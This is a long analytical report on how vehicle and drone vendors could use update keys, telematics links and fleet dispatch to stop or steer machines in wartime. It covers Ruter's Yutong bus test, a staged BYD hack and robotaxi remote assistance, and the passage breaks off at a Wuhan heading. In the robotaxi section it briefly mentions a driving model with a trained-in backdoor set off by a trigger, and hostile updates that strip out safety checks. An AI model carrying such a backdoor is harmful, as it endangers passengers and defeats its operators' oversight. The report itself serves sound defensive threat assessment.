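# Remote control of autonomous vehicles and drones by a vendor's AI in wartime: the threat model and its limits

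## What a vendor can still reach after the sale

A connected vehicle keeps exchanging data with its manufacturer's computers after it is sold. The manufacturer uses the link to diagnose faults remotely, send new software and run services such as a phone app that warms up the car. Driverless taxis depend on such a link, and many drones have a looser one that runs through an app and a user account.

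The vendor is the company that makes or supplies the vehicle, the drone or the software that drives it. The operator is whoever runs the machine day to day, such as a bus company, a taxi service, an army unit or a private owner. The operator owns the machine after the sale, but the vendor keeps a good deal of technical control over it. Governments have started to worry about what that control would mean in a war if the vendor were based in an enemy country or took orders from one.

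### From the server to the brakes

When an owner taps a phone app to start the heating in a parked car, the phone usually has no direct connection to the car. The request goes to the vendor's cloud platform, which checks that the account may control the car and sends an instruction over the 4G or 5G network. *Security Analysis of LTE Connectivity in Connected Cars* (Bitsikas, Veara and Ranganathan, 2025) describes that mobile link as persistent, because diagnostics and updates rely on it.

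A vendor's instruction arrives at the telematics unit, the box that holds the car's SIM card. *Towards Understanding and Characterizing Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Connected Vehicles through Real-World Exploits* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes how the unit then puts the message on the CAN bus, the internal network on which the car's control units exchange short messages. A typical connected car has hundreds of control units, which together run the battery, door locks, engine, brakes and steering.

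A gateway, a small computer that passes some messages and drops others, often sits between the telematics unit and the parts that move the car. How far a remote command gets depends on how strict the gateway is. A request for heating has to reach the climate unit, but few everyday services need a message from the internet to reach the brakes. NHTSA's *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022), guidance from the US road safety regulator, covers the connections between wireless units and the systems for braking, steering, propulsion and power. *Smartphones on Wheels* (Uznańska, 2025), a study for the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, describes similar Chinese rules, which include dividing the in-car network into security zones and checking that every remote command is authentic and unaltered. This check blocks forged commands but not the vendor's own, which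 are authentic by definition.

Vendors have a good reason to monitor a vehicle's battery remotely, and a 2025 Norwegian test of a Chinese-built electric bus focused on that connection. Steering and brakes are usually harder to reach remotely, although the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2024) notes that in some models a wireless signal could in theory control nearly every function, including steering and brakes.

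The vendor's own servers are also where outsiders find the most security flaws. Wang and colleagues ran eight hacking competitions in China between January 2023 and April 2024, on 48 vehicles from 19 manufacturers. The competitions and reports from individual researchers produced 649 confirmed flaws, of which 37.8% were in the cloud platform and 32.0% in the entertainment system. More than a third were authorization flaws, meaning that the system failed to check properly whether the person making a request was allowed to make it. These counts are a rough guide at best, because they depend on where the contestants chose to look. Wang and colleagues also cite a Kia flaw from September 2024 that let an attacker control a car remotely using only its licence plate number. A flaw in a server matters more than a flaw in one car's dashboard, because many cars of the same brand take instructions from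 the server.

### Updates and the key that signs them

A vendor's existing remote commands would let it lock a vehicle's doors, stop it charging and perhaps prevent it from starting, but do little more. Because these commands are software, the vendor can also replace them with others.

The vendor sends new software through over-the-air updates, which reach the vehicle by radio, usually over the same mobile link. *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026) describes the typical sequence. The vehicle downloads the package into a spare area of memory and checks its signature and version. It switches to the new software at the next restart and checks the signature again as it boots.

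Those checks rely on code signing. The vendor holds a private key, a secret number, and each vehicle stores the matching public key in protected hardware. The public key can confirm a signature but not make one. A large carmaker uses a small hierarchy of private keys, in which a root key authorises intermediate keys that sign the software. Each package contains the program and a manifest, which lists the version, the intended control unit and a counter that prevents anyone from reinstalling an older, weaker version. The signature covers both the program and the manifest, so the check fails if anyone alters a single character on the way.

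A valid signature establishes where the software came from, but the vehicle has no way to check whether the software is harmless.

Taking control of a vehicle is much easier with the signing key than by ordinary hacking. *Connected and Exposed* (2025) recounts a well-known case in which hackers entered a car through its Uconnect entertainment system, reached the CAN bus, and then disabled the brakes, cut the engine and controlled the steering from more than a mile away. They had to find a vulnerability, cross from the entertainment system to the driving network and craft messages that would work on that car, and the manufacturer could shut them out again with a patch. Whoever holds the signing key can skip those steps, because every vehicle of the model accepts the software as genuine, and the next patch comes from the same source. Medam and Bruce therefore say that the security of the entire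 fleet depends on strict control of the private keys.

The signature check that stops thieves from installing their own software also stops the operator. A bus company that distrusts the latest update cannot install its own replacement, because it cannot sign one.

To guard against stolen keys, Uptane, an update framework designed for cars, splits signing among five roles, each with its own private key, as the survey *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles* (2019) explains. The more general framework behind Uptane can also require several signatures before a device accepts an update, which *ASSURED* (2018) describes as protection against a compromised key. In the arrangement the survey describes, however, the administrator of the carmaker's own repository holds all five roles. The scheme therefore protects the vendor from thieves but does not reduce the vendor's own power unless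 someone else holds one of the keys.

"The vendor" may be more than one company. In an example from Medam and Bruce, a chip maker controls the first check at start-up, while the carmaker holds the keys for later updates.

### The same path in a drone

Live commands to a drone take a shorter path, which often bypasses the vendor. The pilot moves a stick or marks a route on the ground station, which may be just a handheld controller with a screen. The command travels over a radio link, commonly at 2.4 or 5.8 GHz, or over a mobile or satellite link for flights beyond the pilot's sight. It reaches the flight controller, the onboard computer that drives the motors to keep the drone stable and carry out commands. Rout and Kumar (2025), in *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles*, find much the same layout across drones of different makes and purposes.

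The radio link mainly exposes a drone to outsiders rather than to the vendor. MAVLink, a common message format for drones, is unencrypted by default. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) examines how legitimate-looking commands can redirect an aircraft without changing its built-in software.

The vendor's influence comes through the firmware, the built-in software. The code for open-source autopilots such as PX4 and ArduPilot is public. Entry-level consumer drones come with closed firmware, and according to *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026), an analyst has to start from raw memory images taken off the hardware. Manufacturers also typically preload geofencing, the software limits on where a drone may fly.

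A vendor can also keep some control through the owner's account. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, requires owners to log in online to activate updated software or firmware, and it restricts aircraft whose owners don't. In China, according to DJI's *Application Activation and Aircraft Binding*, users must log in through the control app at least once every three months. The requirement seems looser elsewhere. In the forum thread *Connecting the DJI RC to WiFi* (2023), a company administrator told an owner that the controller needs the internet for activation and firmware updates, but that the drone flies without it afterwards. DJI's *User Guide* describes a Local Data Mode that cuts the flight app off from the internet, though DJI has also said that a new drone must first be activated with an account.

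If an owner activated a drone last year and has kept it offline since, the vendor cannot send it anything new and is limited to whatever the firmware already contains. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), which added foreign-made drones to the US communications regulator's list of unacceptable security risks, quotes a government finding that such drones can be "disabled at will via software updates". That is plausible for a drone that still takes updates, but much less so for one that has stopped taking them.

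### Who could use the access

A vendor acting alone has the keys, servers and product engineers it needs to sabotage its own customers, but it normally has no reason to. It would risk heavy legal and reputational losses if anyone found out, and the Swedish Institute of International Affairs cautions against assuming that Chinese firms, or their government, would accept those losses.

A state that can compel a vendor to use its remaining access does not have to break into anything, because the vendor's staff would carry out the order with the vendor's own tools. The main official statement of this concern is *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025), a rule on connected cars from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The rule holds that Chinese and Russian law both give the state such powers.

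An intruder who breaks into the vendor's servers needs neither legal power nor the vendor's cooperation. The Bureau cites the SolarWinds operation, discovered in December 2020, as a precedent. Russian foreign intelligence delivered malware through an update to a commercial software platform, affecting more than 18,000 users, including nine US government agencies. The case shows that the method works on update systems in general, but it involved no vehicles, so how well the method would work on cars is uncertain.

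What an intruder can do depends on which of the vendor's machines they break into. An intruder on the command platform can send existing commands. One who controls only the update server can withhold updates, but to install new software they also need the signing key or access to the vendor's development process before the software is signed. Buying from a vendor in a friendly country doesn't remove these risks, because a hostile government that can't give the vendor orders can still try to hack it.

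### Stopping, spoiling and steering

Disabling a vehicle or drone means stopping it or preventing it from starting or flying. This is the easiest attack to carry out, because one command or one broken update may be enough, and the attacker doesn't have to monitor the machine's surroundings or stay connected to it afterwards.

A vendor that degrades a machine leaves it running, but badly. A bus might have half its range, a truck might be stuck at reduced power, or a drone might have a poor position fix. Operators may well mistake this for an ordinary fault, which makes the interference slower to detect and harder to attribute.

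Takeover means making a machine go somewhere or do something its operator does not want. This is far harder with an ordinary car, because someone at a distance has to see the road with very little delay and steer continuously, and each car needs its own remote driver. The hackers in the Uconnect case could turn the wheel, but driving the car across a city requires much more than that.

Software that drives or flies the machine makes remote control much easier. An automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human at the wheel, already detects the road and works the steering and brakes. Whoever controls it can change its destination or its rules and leave the driving to it. One software change can alter the behaviour of a whole fleet, without a pilot for each machine. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives the example of an update that causes a car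 to open a door while it is moving. Teleoperation, in which a distant human steers over a live link, still needs a pilot, while remote assistance, in which the human only answers a question or suggests a path, needs much less human involvement.

The same software is hard to inspect. In leading systems, the Bureau points out, a neural network determines the response to a given situation, rather than any single line of code. Even a carmaker that buys the system probably does not know everything that went into its training. An inspector who compares two versions may see that something has changed but not how the car will behave differently.

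For now this applies to a minority of vehicles. Rhodium Group's *Car Trouble*, an analysis of the 2024 draft of the American rule, reports that the Commerce Department chose its targets by asking which parts send data into and out of the vehicle and which allow remote manipulation. The department then limited the ban on driving software to Level 3 and above, where the system takes over the driving, at least under set conditions. Most cars on the road at the time were at Level 2 or below.

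### Standing access, backdoors and a test for threats

Nearly all of the access described above is standing access, meaning the routine remote access that a vendor keeps for updates, diagnostics or support, and that a buyer knows about or could discover by inspection. A backdoor is a concealed means of access, or a concealed function, that someone installed on purpose. Public debate tends to confuse the two, which leads people to underestimate or overestimate the risk. An inspection that finds no backdoor does not rule out vendor control, because a vendor with the signing key may not need one. A SIM card that connects a vehicle to its manufacturer is not evidence of bad intent, since connected cars in general have one, whatever their country of origin.

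This kind of threat needs a route, someone willing to use it, and conditions in which it works. The route is the best documented of the three.

People disagree about whether vendors would be willing to use their access in this way. During the consultation on the American rule, one commenter called the threats hypothetical and argued that Chinese and Russian companies have an incentive not to exploit such weaknesses, to avoid a conflict. The Bureau conceded that many of the risks are forward-looking, but replied that the strategic benefit of exploiting the weaknesses might outweigh the harm. Uznańska thinks that offensive use by China cannot be ruled out, above all in wartime. These arguments are based on incentives, laws and capabilities rather than on an observed order to a carmaker.

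To receive a vendor's message, a vehicle needs mobile coverage, and its gateway has to let the message through. In the sequence that Medam and Bruce describe, new software takes effect only at the next restart, so an update sent to a bus in mid-journey would normally do nothing until the driver switched the bus off and on again. A country at war can order its mobile networks to cut the vendor's connection. That would block new commands and updates, but it would not remove software already installed on the vehicles.

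## Stopping buses and cars through the maintenance link

Most of what the public knows about a vendor's power to stop a vehicle comes from one test run in Norway in 2025 by Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus. Ruter wanted to find out what the maker of its newest electric buses could see and do remotely.

### Two buses in a mine

In August 2025 Ruter drove two buses into a mine at Sandvika, near Oslo, where security specialists could study how each bus communicated while the rock blocked mobile signals. Bus-News, a trade site, calls the exercise the "Lion Cage" test. One bus was new and made by Yutong, a Chinese company that sells more buses than any other, and the other was three years old and made by VDL, a Dutch manufacturer.

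Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, a summary published that October, addresses whether the cameras on board could send pictures out of the bus and whether the supplier could use its digital access to interfere with the bus. The cameras could not send pictures out because they had no internet connection. The VDL bus could not receive over-the-air updates, so Ruter found little to examine on the second question. The Yutong bus could receive them, and the mobile connection through its Romanian SIM card gave the manufacturer access to the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could "in theory" stop the bus or leave it unable to run.

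Ruter inferred this from the access it had found. It reported no actual shutdown, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026). The test therefore establishes a route from the mobile network to the power system, but not what message would stop the bus or whether that message would work while the bus was moving.

In Supercar Blondie's *Norwegian city buys 300 Chinese electric buses before making startling discovery*, Arild Tjomsland, a cybersecurity adviser at the University of South-Eastern Norway, said that the bus could be stopped, turned off or sent updates that destroy the technology it runs on. The last would be the worst for an operator. Drivers can restart a bus that someone has switched off, but a bus with ruined control software probably needs a workshop, and repairing a whole fleet would take many mechanics at once.

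The specialists also found flaws in a Chinese update platform used by Yutong and other customers. Ruter told the platform's provider, which fixed them. Such flaws offer a route for an intruder rather than the vendor, through a company that the bus operator may never have heard of.

The systems inside the bus had few connections to one another, and only one path led from outside the bus to anything critical, so Ruter could block or delay incoming messages fairly easily. Ruter compared the bus's functionality to that of a 2016 car and expected later models to be harder to isolate. Its chief executive, Bernt Reitan Jenssen, told the newspaper *Aftenposten* that the results were not as bad as he had feared.

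Ruter did not report any attempt by Yutong to interfere with a bus. The Associated Press reported that Ruter also found no way to drive one remotely. Movia, which organises bus services around Copenhagen, linked this to the cameras being offline, so nobody at a distance can see the road.

### What Yutong denies

Yutong rejected the findings and called remote control "technically impossible". According to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway*, the company said its telematics unit has no physical link to steering, propulsion or braking. It also said updates need the operator's explicit approval and change only comfort functions, user interfaces and diagnostic software.

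If the first claim is right, it rules out the most frightening scenarios, in which someone in China swerves a bus or disables its brakes. It does less to address Ruter's finding, which concerned the battery and power supply, because an electric bus stops when it loses power even if its steering is protected. The two companies directly contradict each other only on whether the mobile link reaches anything the bus needs to move. Ruter has the better evidence on that point, because its specialists examined a bus and named the system they could reach, while Yutong issued a general denial. A second team could settle this by repeating the test on the same model.

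The claims about approval and content describe how updates normally work. Yutong says its update system is certified under UN Regulation 156, which covers how manufacturers manage software updates. But a company that writes the consent prompt can probably also write software that skips it, unless separate hardware in the bus enforces the approval requirement. The same applies to the assurance that updates don't change the control systems.

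It is also unclear what the Norwegian experts concluded. Movia told the Associated Press that advisers from the University of South-Eastern Norway had presented the findings at a conference, and that the findings showed neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. This seems to contradict Ruter, and also Tjomsland, who works at the same university. Most likely, "take control" meant driving the bus. If so, everyone agrees that the bus could not be driven remotely, and the advisers' statement does not settle whether it could be disabled.

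The sharpest criticism came from the German trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis, whose article *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’* objected that Ruter had compared a new, heavily connected Chinese bus with an old European one that had no online functions. It said a fair comparison would have used a recent model from a large European manufacturer. The magazine also suspected a political motive, because three weeks before publication Jenssen had argued for stricter safety requirements in bus tenders on a panel with Norway's transport minister.

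The objection about the VDL bus is sound, but it affects only the comparison, not what the specialists found in the Yutong bus. The test cannot show that Chinese buses are more exposed than European ones, because it included no comparable European bus. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* points out that Mercedes has introduced over-the-air updates on its new eIntouro. Ruter has since stressed that its findings apply to connected vehicles in general.

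Accounts differ on whether Ruter and Yutong spoke about the test. Nahverkehrspraxis wrote that Ruter did not involve Yutong before, during or after it. OKDIARIO's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain* says that Ruter gave the company the report before publication and found that its comments added context without changing the main technical results.

### Whether it is a backdoor

Some commentators made much stronger claims than Ruter. Thubron's *Europe fears Chinese EV buses on its roads could be shut down* quotes a post claiming that Yutong could "remotely detonate" its buses by overheating the batteries. Ruter's summary does not include this claim. Money.bg's *Yutong, които продават автобуси и в България, могат да блокират дистанционно возилата*, a Bulgarian report based on British newspapers, called the access a built-in backdoor and said the SIM card was undocumented.

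On this evidence, the link is standing access rather than a backdoor, because a backdoor has to be concealed and the evidence for concealment is thin. Yutong markets its telematics system as Link+, and the system won a prize at Busworld, the industry's trade fair in Brussels, shortly before Ruter published. In a statement with its British importer, Yutong explained that customers can turn the connection off by cutting power to the device or removing the SIM card. A company hiding a backdoor would be unlikely to tell customers how to close it. Some buyers may well not have known how far the link reached into the power system, which is a serious failure of disclosure, but the specialists found it by inspecting the bus.

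Money.bg describes a contrasting case, that of the Polish trainmaker Newag. Its trains began to lock up after visits to a competitor's workshops, and Polish hackers reported finding undocumented functions in the software, which are much closer to a backdoor than a maintenance link is. Nobody has reported such a function in a Yutong bus, but Ruter's test does not exclude one, since a hidden function might show no sign until someone used it. Norway's National Security Authority warns in general terms that someone could plant hidden backdoors in digital components for later use, but it does not accuse any busmaker.

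Most newspapers used the phrase "kill switch", which is misleading because it suggests a purpose-built device. MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"* explained that the bus contains no single physical switch. Ruter described a maintenance connection that someone could misuse.

### Denmark

Movia asked Denmark's civil protection agency about the same risk on 18 August 2025, before Ruter had published anything, and the agency replied on 3 September. Copenhagen's finance department (Økonomiforvaltningen) attached the reply to a briefing for city politicians, *Opdateret faktanotat fra Movia om kinesiske elbusser* (2025). The agency knew of no case in which anyone had remotely deactivated an electric bus. It warned that components from any manufacturer could have flaws, and it advised Movia to consider whether one compromised component, shared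 by many buses, could allow an attack on part or all of the fleet.

Movia had good reason to take that advice seriously, because 420 of the 613 electric buses in its daily service came from three Chinese companies, Yutong, BYD and Golden Dragon. Yutong alone supplied 262. Another 49 came from Ebusco, a company based in the Netherlands that has its buses assembled in China, mostly from Chinese parts. The two groups total 469, which matches the number of Chinese-built buses reported in the press. Movia's contracts with bus companies can run for up to 14 years, and it has no right to demand different vehicles during that time.

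After the Norwegian results, Movia commissioned a wider review from the accounting firm EY and released it on 16 September 2026. According to Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026), EY found real but manageable risks in electric buses and no grounds for treating Chinese ones as generally less secure. It attributed the risks to remote connections, software updates and advanced driver assistance, regardless of the manufacturer. EY recommended stricter contract terms, including prompt reporting of incidents and the ability to disconnect functions when the threat rises.

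EY based this review on questionnaires and documents and did not technically test any buses, EconoTimes reported. Yutong, which now cites the review when journalists ask about security, scored 100% for documented alignment on software updates. That score means Yutong's paperwork describes a good update process, but it cannot show what Yutong's engineers could do if someone ordered them to ignore that process. The review is better evidence against the idea that Chinese manufacturers are unusually careless than against the risk of wartime orders.

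### Britain

In November 2025, Britain's Department for Transport and National Cyber Security Centre began looking into the Norwegian findings. On 4 January 2026, *HUNDREDS of British buses have Chinese 'kill switch'* (Chapman, 2026), a GB News report, said officials thought China could shut down buses on British roads over the internet. Other coverage of the inquiry was milder. *İngiltere’de Çinli elektrikli otobüs krizi*, a Turkish summary by DonanımHaber, said officials considered a remote shutdown "technically possible", had no evidence that anyone had attempted one, and did not plan to block sales. A source close to the inquiry saw no serious risk at that stage.

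In late March the junior transport minister, Lightwood, was still declining to disclose anything about Britain's inquiry until the government had updated Parliament's Transport Committee (*Buses*, 2026). Some accounts treat those January reports as the result of the inquiry. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, states that Britain concluded its investigation on 3 January, which is wrong, or at least premature.

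The Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, gave the update in a letter dated 22 May, which the committee published on 3 June 2026. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026) summarises it. Alexander wrote that England had just over 600 Yutong buses, about 2% of all its buses and, by her figures, about 12% of its electric ones. She also wrote that the Vehicle Certification Agency, which approves vehicles for sale, had found that the arrangements for updating the buses met government expectations. Under those arrangements, updates are installed in a workshop or garage, not remotely.

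The letter and the headlines conflict less than they seem to, because the newspapers described what the connection might allow and Alexander described how bus companies use it. If Yutong's British buses physically cannot accept software over the air, the most damaging route in the Norwegian test is closed. If they can, and are protected only by a protocol of not sending it, a vendor acting under wartime orders would ignore that protocol. Alexander's statement that the protocol "requires" workshop updates fits either case. Her assurance also covers only updates, which leaves open whether the diagnostic link could carry a command to the power system.

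### Australia

In *Answer to question on notice*, Steel (2025), the minister responsible for Canberra's buses, told a member of the territory's assembly that over-the-air updates were disabled on the city's Yutong buses and had never been enabled. Transport Canberra installs new software itself. Yutong's local distributor also told Transport Canberra that it does not supply the European model in question in Australia.

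Transport Canberra opened a second investigation after the British headlines of January 2026 (Nothling and Frost, *Transport Canberra launches investigation into cybersecurity risks in Chinese-built electric buses*). An initial check had found no vulnerabilities. All 102 buses were still in service on 30 June 2026 (Cheyne, 2026, *Answer to question on notice*).

Ruter's test prompted the British inquiry, and press reports about the British inquiry prompted Canberra's second one, so these inquiries should not count as separate confirmations. They do show that the same manufacturer's buses differ from market to market and can be bought with or without remote access. Singapore's transport authority likewise says that its 20 existing Yutong buses cannot receive over-the-air updates, and that staff have to update them on site through a cable.

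Norway's government has since taken a position close to Ruter's. In an August 2026 consultation paper, *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse*, the transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) accepts that a supplier with direct access for updates and diagnostics could affect how a bus works, and that this can be true of modern buses from any country, including diesel ones. The ministry thinks it unlikely that Chinese actors would launch cyberattacks on their own country's vehicle brands. It worries more about supplier concentration, because an attack on a single supplier could put a large share of Norway's buses out of action.

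### What carmakers can already do

Ruter has grown a little impatient with the attention on its buses. In *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa*, Viseth (2026) quotes the company suggesting that anyone who wants to talk about naivety should perhaps look at the country's cars.

The ability to stop a Yutong bus remotely is inferred from the maintenance access, whereas some American cars offer remote stopping as an advertised service. OKDIARIO reports that General Motors can use OnStar, its connected-car service, to prevent a stolen car from restarting. If the thief is already driving, OnStar can slow the car to idle speed while the brakes and steering keep working. A related function, Drive Block, lets authorised fleet managers disable their own vehicles remotely.

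Using these functions requires no new software or stolen signing key, because the car already accepts the command and the company's staff already have a procedure for sending it. The ordinary owner's protection is the company's rules about when to send it. Those rules work well against a dishonest employee or a mistaken police report, but they would be less effective against a government that could give the company orders or an intruder who had taken over the system that applies the rules.

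OnStar's design also shows what a careful manufacturer thinks is safe. Blocking a restart affects a parked car, and the slowdown lets the driver steer to the side of the road. Cutting power abruptly at speed would be much more dangerous, and none of OnStar's published functions appears to do this. An attacker limited to the existing commands would therefore probably leave cars unable to start rather than cause crashes.

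A remote command can also make a Tesla move. Owners can use a phone app to make a parked car drive to them or to another spot, and the car's own software does the driving. The Associated Press reported that American regulators opened an investigation in January 2025 after crashes involving the feature.

Many carmakers can monitor their cars more easily than they can control them. For an Australian television investigation in 2026, an unnamed insider at the Chinese manufacturer XPeng allegedly tracked a journalist's car, reporting its location, speed, seat occupancy and steering-wheel angle, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Took Control Of A BYD For TV*. A steering-angle reading on a server shows that the car sends out data, but it doesn't show that anyone could send the car a steering command.

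### The BYD demonstration

In September 2026 the same programme, the ABC's *Four Corners*, showed Dan Hreszczuk, a security researcher, interfering with a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese plug-in hybrid pickup, while a journalist drove it. Hreszczuk locked the doors, played loud music, listened through the microphone, ran the wipers and switched off the headlights at night.

*BYD Shark 6* (2026), published by Hreszczuk's firm, Fortify Labs, explains that the programme had asked the firm to simulate a manufacturer's access to the car and demonstrate how someone could abuse it. The exercise did not include breaking into the car. The researchers owned it and needed physical access to install their software on its central screen unit, after which they could control the software remotely. They had taken out BYD's SIM card beforehand and used their own mobile connection, so BYD's servers played no part.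 Viewers could easily have concluded instead that Hreszczuk had broken in over the internet or used BYD's own connection.

The lights and wipers, the most alarming part of the demonstration, required a different method. Hreszczuk spliced a small computer into the wiring of the car's internal network, where it imitated a control unit that an attacker had already compromised. The demonstration therefore did not test whether the car's gateway would let a message from the screen unit or the telematics unit reach the lights, which is the question that matters most for a remote attack. It also did not show anyone stopping, braking or steering the car.

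BYD reproduced part of the hack and replied within days. In Carscoops' *BYD Says 'Hacker' Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring As Aussie Documentary Slammed* (2026), the company says the researcher loaded an untrusted app onto the screen unit through a debugging function that is normally off. It also says a driver would have to accept an on-screen prompt before the app could use the microphone or location data. The documentary had not mentioned the prompt. BYD's account of the wiring matches Fortify Labs' account.

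Fortify Labs gave BYD some credit for separating the systems inside the screen unit, which kept the researchers away from more sensitive components such as the cameras, though they did not try to defeat the separation. They added that the same method of entry would work on other manufacturers' Android-based screens if those had not been locked down, and that buyers should not blindly trust carmakers from any country.

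The broadcast is therefore weaker evidence about vendors than Ruter's test. Ruter started with an unmodified bus and looked for what the manufacturer could reach. Fortify Labs assumed the manufacturer had access and showed what a person with some control over a car could do to the people inside it. That assumption is reasonable, given that BYD plans to fix the vulnerability by sending the affected cars an over-the-air update.

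## What central systems can do to driverless cars

A vendor may be able to stop an ordinary connected car remotely but can hardly send it anywhere. A driverless taxi, or robotaxi, steers itself and gets a new destination from a company's computers many times a day.

One company is often both vendor and operator. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, writes the driving software and runs the service in American cities. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, does the same in Wuhan under the name Apollo Go. A hostile vendor becomes a concern when a Chinese company's cars carry passengers in Abu Dhabi or London.

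### What the company's servers do

When a passenger orders a ride, the company's dispatch system picks a nearby car and sends it the pick-up point and destination. The automated driving system on board, not the company's servers, then chooses the lane and speed and decides when to brake, using the car's sensors and a stored map. The servers supply the map and new versions of the driving software, and they connect the car to a human when the software cannot resolve a situation.

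They can also give orders to the whole fleet. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* describes how the company directed its cars in San Francisco to pull over and park during a power cut in December 2025, then returned them to their depots in waves. In November 2026 a California regulator barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company took them off freeways nationwide, according to CNA's *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban* (2026).

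### Advice and remote driving

Remote assistance and teleoperation both involve a person at a screen far from the car, but a remote assistant only advises the car, while a teleoperator drives it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that its remote assistance agents respond to specific requests from a car's onboard system, which can use or reject their advice. The agents do not watch the cars continuously. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports one exception, in which some American staff could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph to clear a traffic lane, but Waymo said this had never happened outside training.

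Tesla allows more remote control. It told US Senator Edward Markey that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Markey questioned seven American companies in February 2026, and his office published their answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need human help.

All seven also said that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice. Markey's staff doubted this because a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American accident investigator, had looked into the case. The onboard system would presumably refuse advice to drive into a wall, because its sensors detect the wall, but it seems less reliable at catching advice that breaks a rule without causing an immediate collision.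 Even so, a dishonest agent at Waymo could mislead only one car at a time, and only if that car had asked for help.

### One remote driver per car

In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 robotaxis and about 70 assistance agents on duty worldwide, or one for every 43 cars. A hostile vendor that wanted people to steer a fleet of that size by hand would need 3,000 of them at the controls at once, one per car. Steering the cars around the clock would take about 12,600 people, if each worked 40 of the week's 168 hours. An attack lasting one hour would take only 3,000. A large state could find 3,000 people, but it would have to train them, build a driving station for each and keep the preparations secret.

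Delay is a harder problem. The video reaches the remote driver late, and the driver's response takes time to travel back. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. If both directions take equally long, the round trip to a centre abroad takes half a second. A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in that time, and about 21 metres if the driver needs another second to react. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can already make remote driving dangerous, which may be why Tesla's speed limit is so low. Delay also limits an attacker who does not care about safety, because the car could crash before it got far.

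Bandwidth is the least certain part of the estimate, because the companies' answers to Markey cover delay but not data rates. If each car sent 5 megabits per second, enough for a few compressed camera views, the whole fleet would send 15 gigabits per second, which a large data centre can handle. But fifty cars bunched around one mobile mast would need 250 megabits per second of upload capacity, a heavy load for most masts, and the delay would grow where the attacker had gathered the cars.

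A new destination fits easily into a one-kilobyte message. Sending one to all 3,000 cars requires no remote drivers and takes about as much data as five seconds of video from a single car. Half a second of delay makes no difference. A hostile takeover of thousands of cars at once would therefore have to use the AI that already drives them.

### Three levels of control

The simplest hostile act is to withdraw support. A vendor can switch off its servers or leave requests unanswered, without sending the cars anything. Several companies told Markey that a car that cannot reach an agent in time will often go into a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a safe waiting state, typically by pulling off the road. The car's own safety logic would still prevent most collisions, but it would also bring the car to a halt.

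How much trouble a halted car causes depends on where it stops. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard for this safe stopped state in SAE J3016, the document that defines the levels of driving automation. He writes that a car that simply pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably should not be classed as Level 4, the level at which a car needs no human driver within set conditions.

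This reliance on support also makes robotaxis harder to defend. If a country cuts the vendor's mobile connection to an electric bus, the driver carries on driving, but cutting the connection to a robotaxi fleet could cause the stoppage the country was trying to prevent.

A vendor can go further and send the cars a command, such as an order to stop or a new destination. The onboard system would still choose a place to pull over, give way to pedestrians and keep to the speed limit. It would probably not reject the destination, because it normally goes where the dispatch system sends it. Several hundred cars could drive lawfully to the same bridge or hospital entrance and jam it, since each car's safety logic does not need to account for where the rest of the fleet is going. Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others, and he suggested that such a jam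 is hard to untangle when the system treats each car as independent.

A false map would work similarly, by making a closed road look open. The sensors should still detect a barrier, but they do not always. In August 2025 an Apollo Go car in Chongqing drove past barriers and warning signs into a construction pit with a passenger on board, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Nearby residents rescued her unharmed.

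Replacing the driving software gives a vendor the most power, because that software contains much of the safety logic. An update could remove the check that rejects bad advice, or change how the car responds to a red light or a person in the road. Only safeguards in separate hardware that the update cannot reach would remain. A brake controller from another manufacturer might be one, but it is designed to prevent skids and cannot detect a bad driving decision.

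A hostile update would normally have to wait for the car's next restart, but probably not for long, because robotaxis return to depots regularly. The engineering is harder, because making a driving system do something harmful and precise on many different streets takes development and testing, much as making it drive well does. A crude change that causes crashes would be easier to write. A vendor that had trained a backdoor into the driving model beforehand could activate it by sending only the trigger, without an update.

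Nobody has reported a vendor deliberately doing any of these things to a fleet. The best evidence about mass stoppage comes from two unintended incidents, both of which mainly involved a loss of support.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

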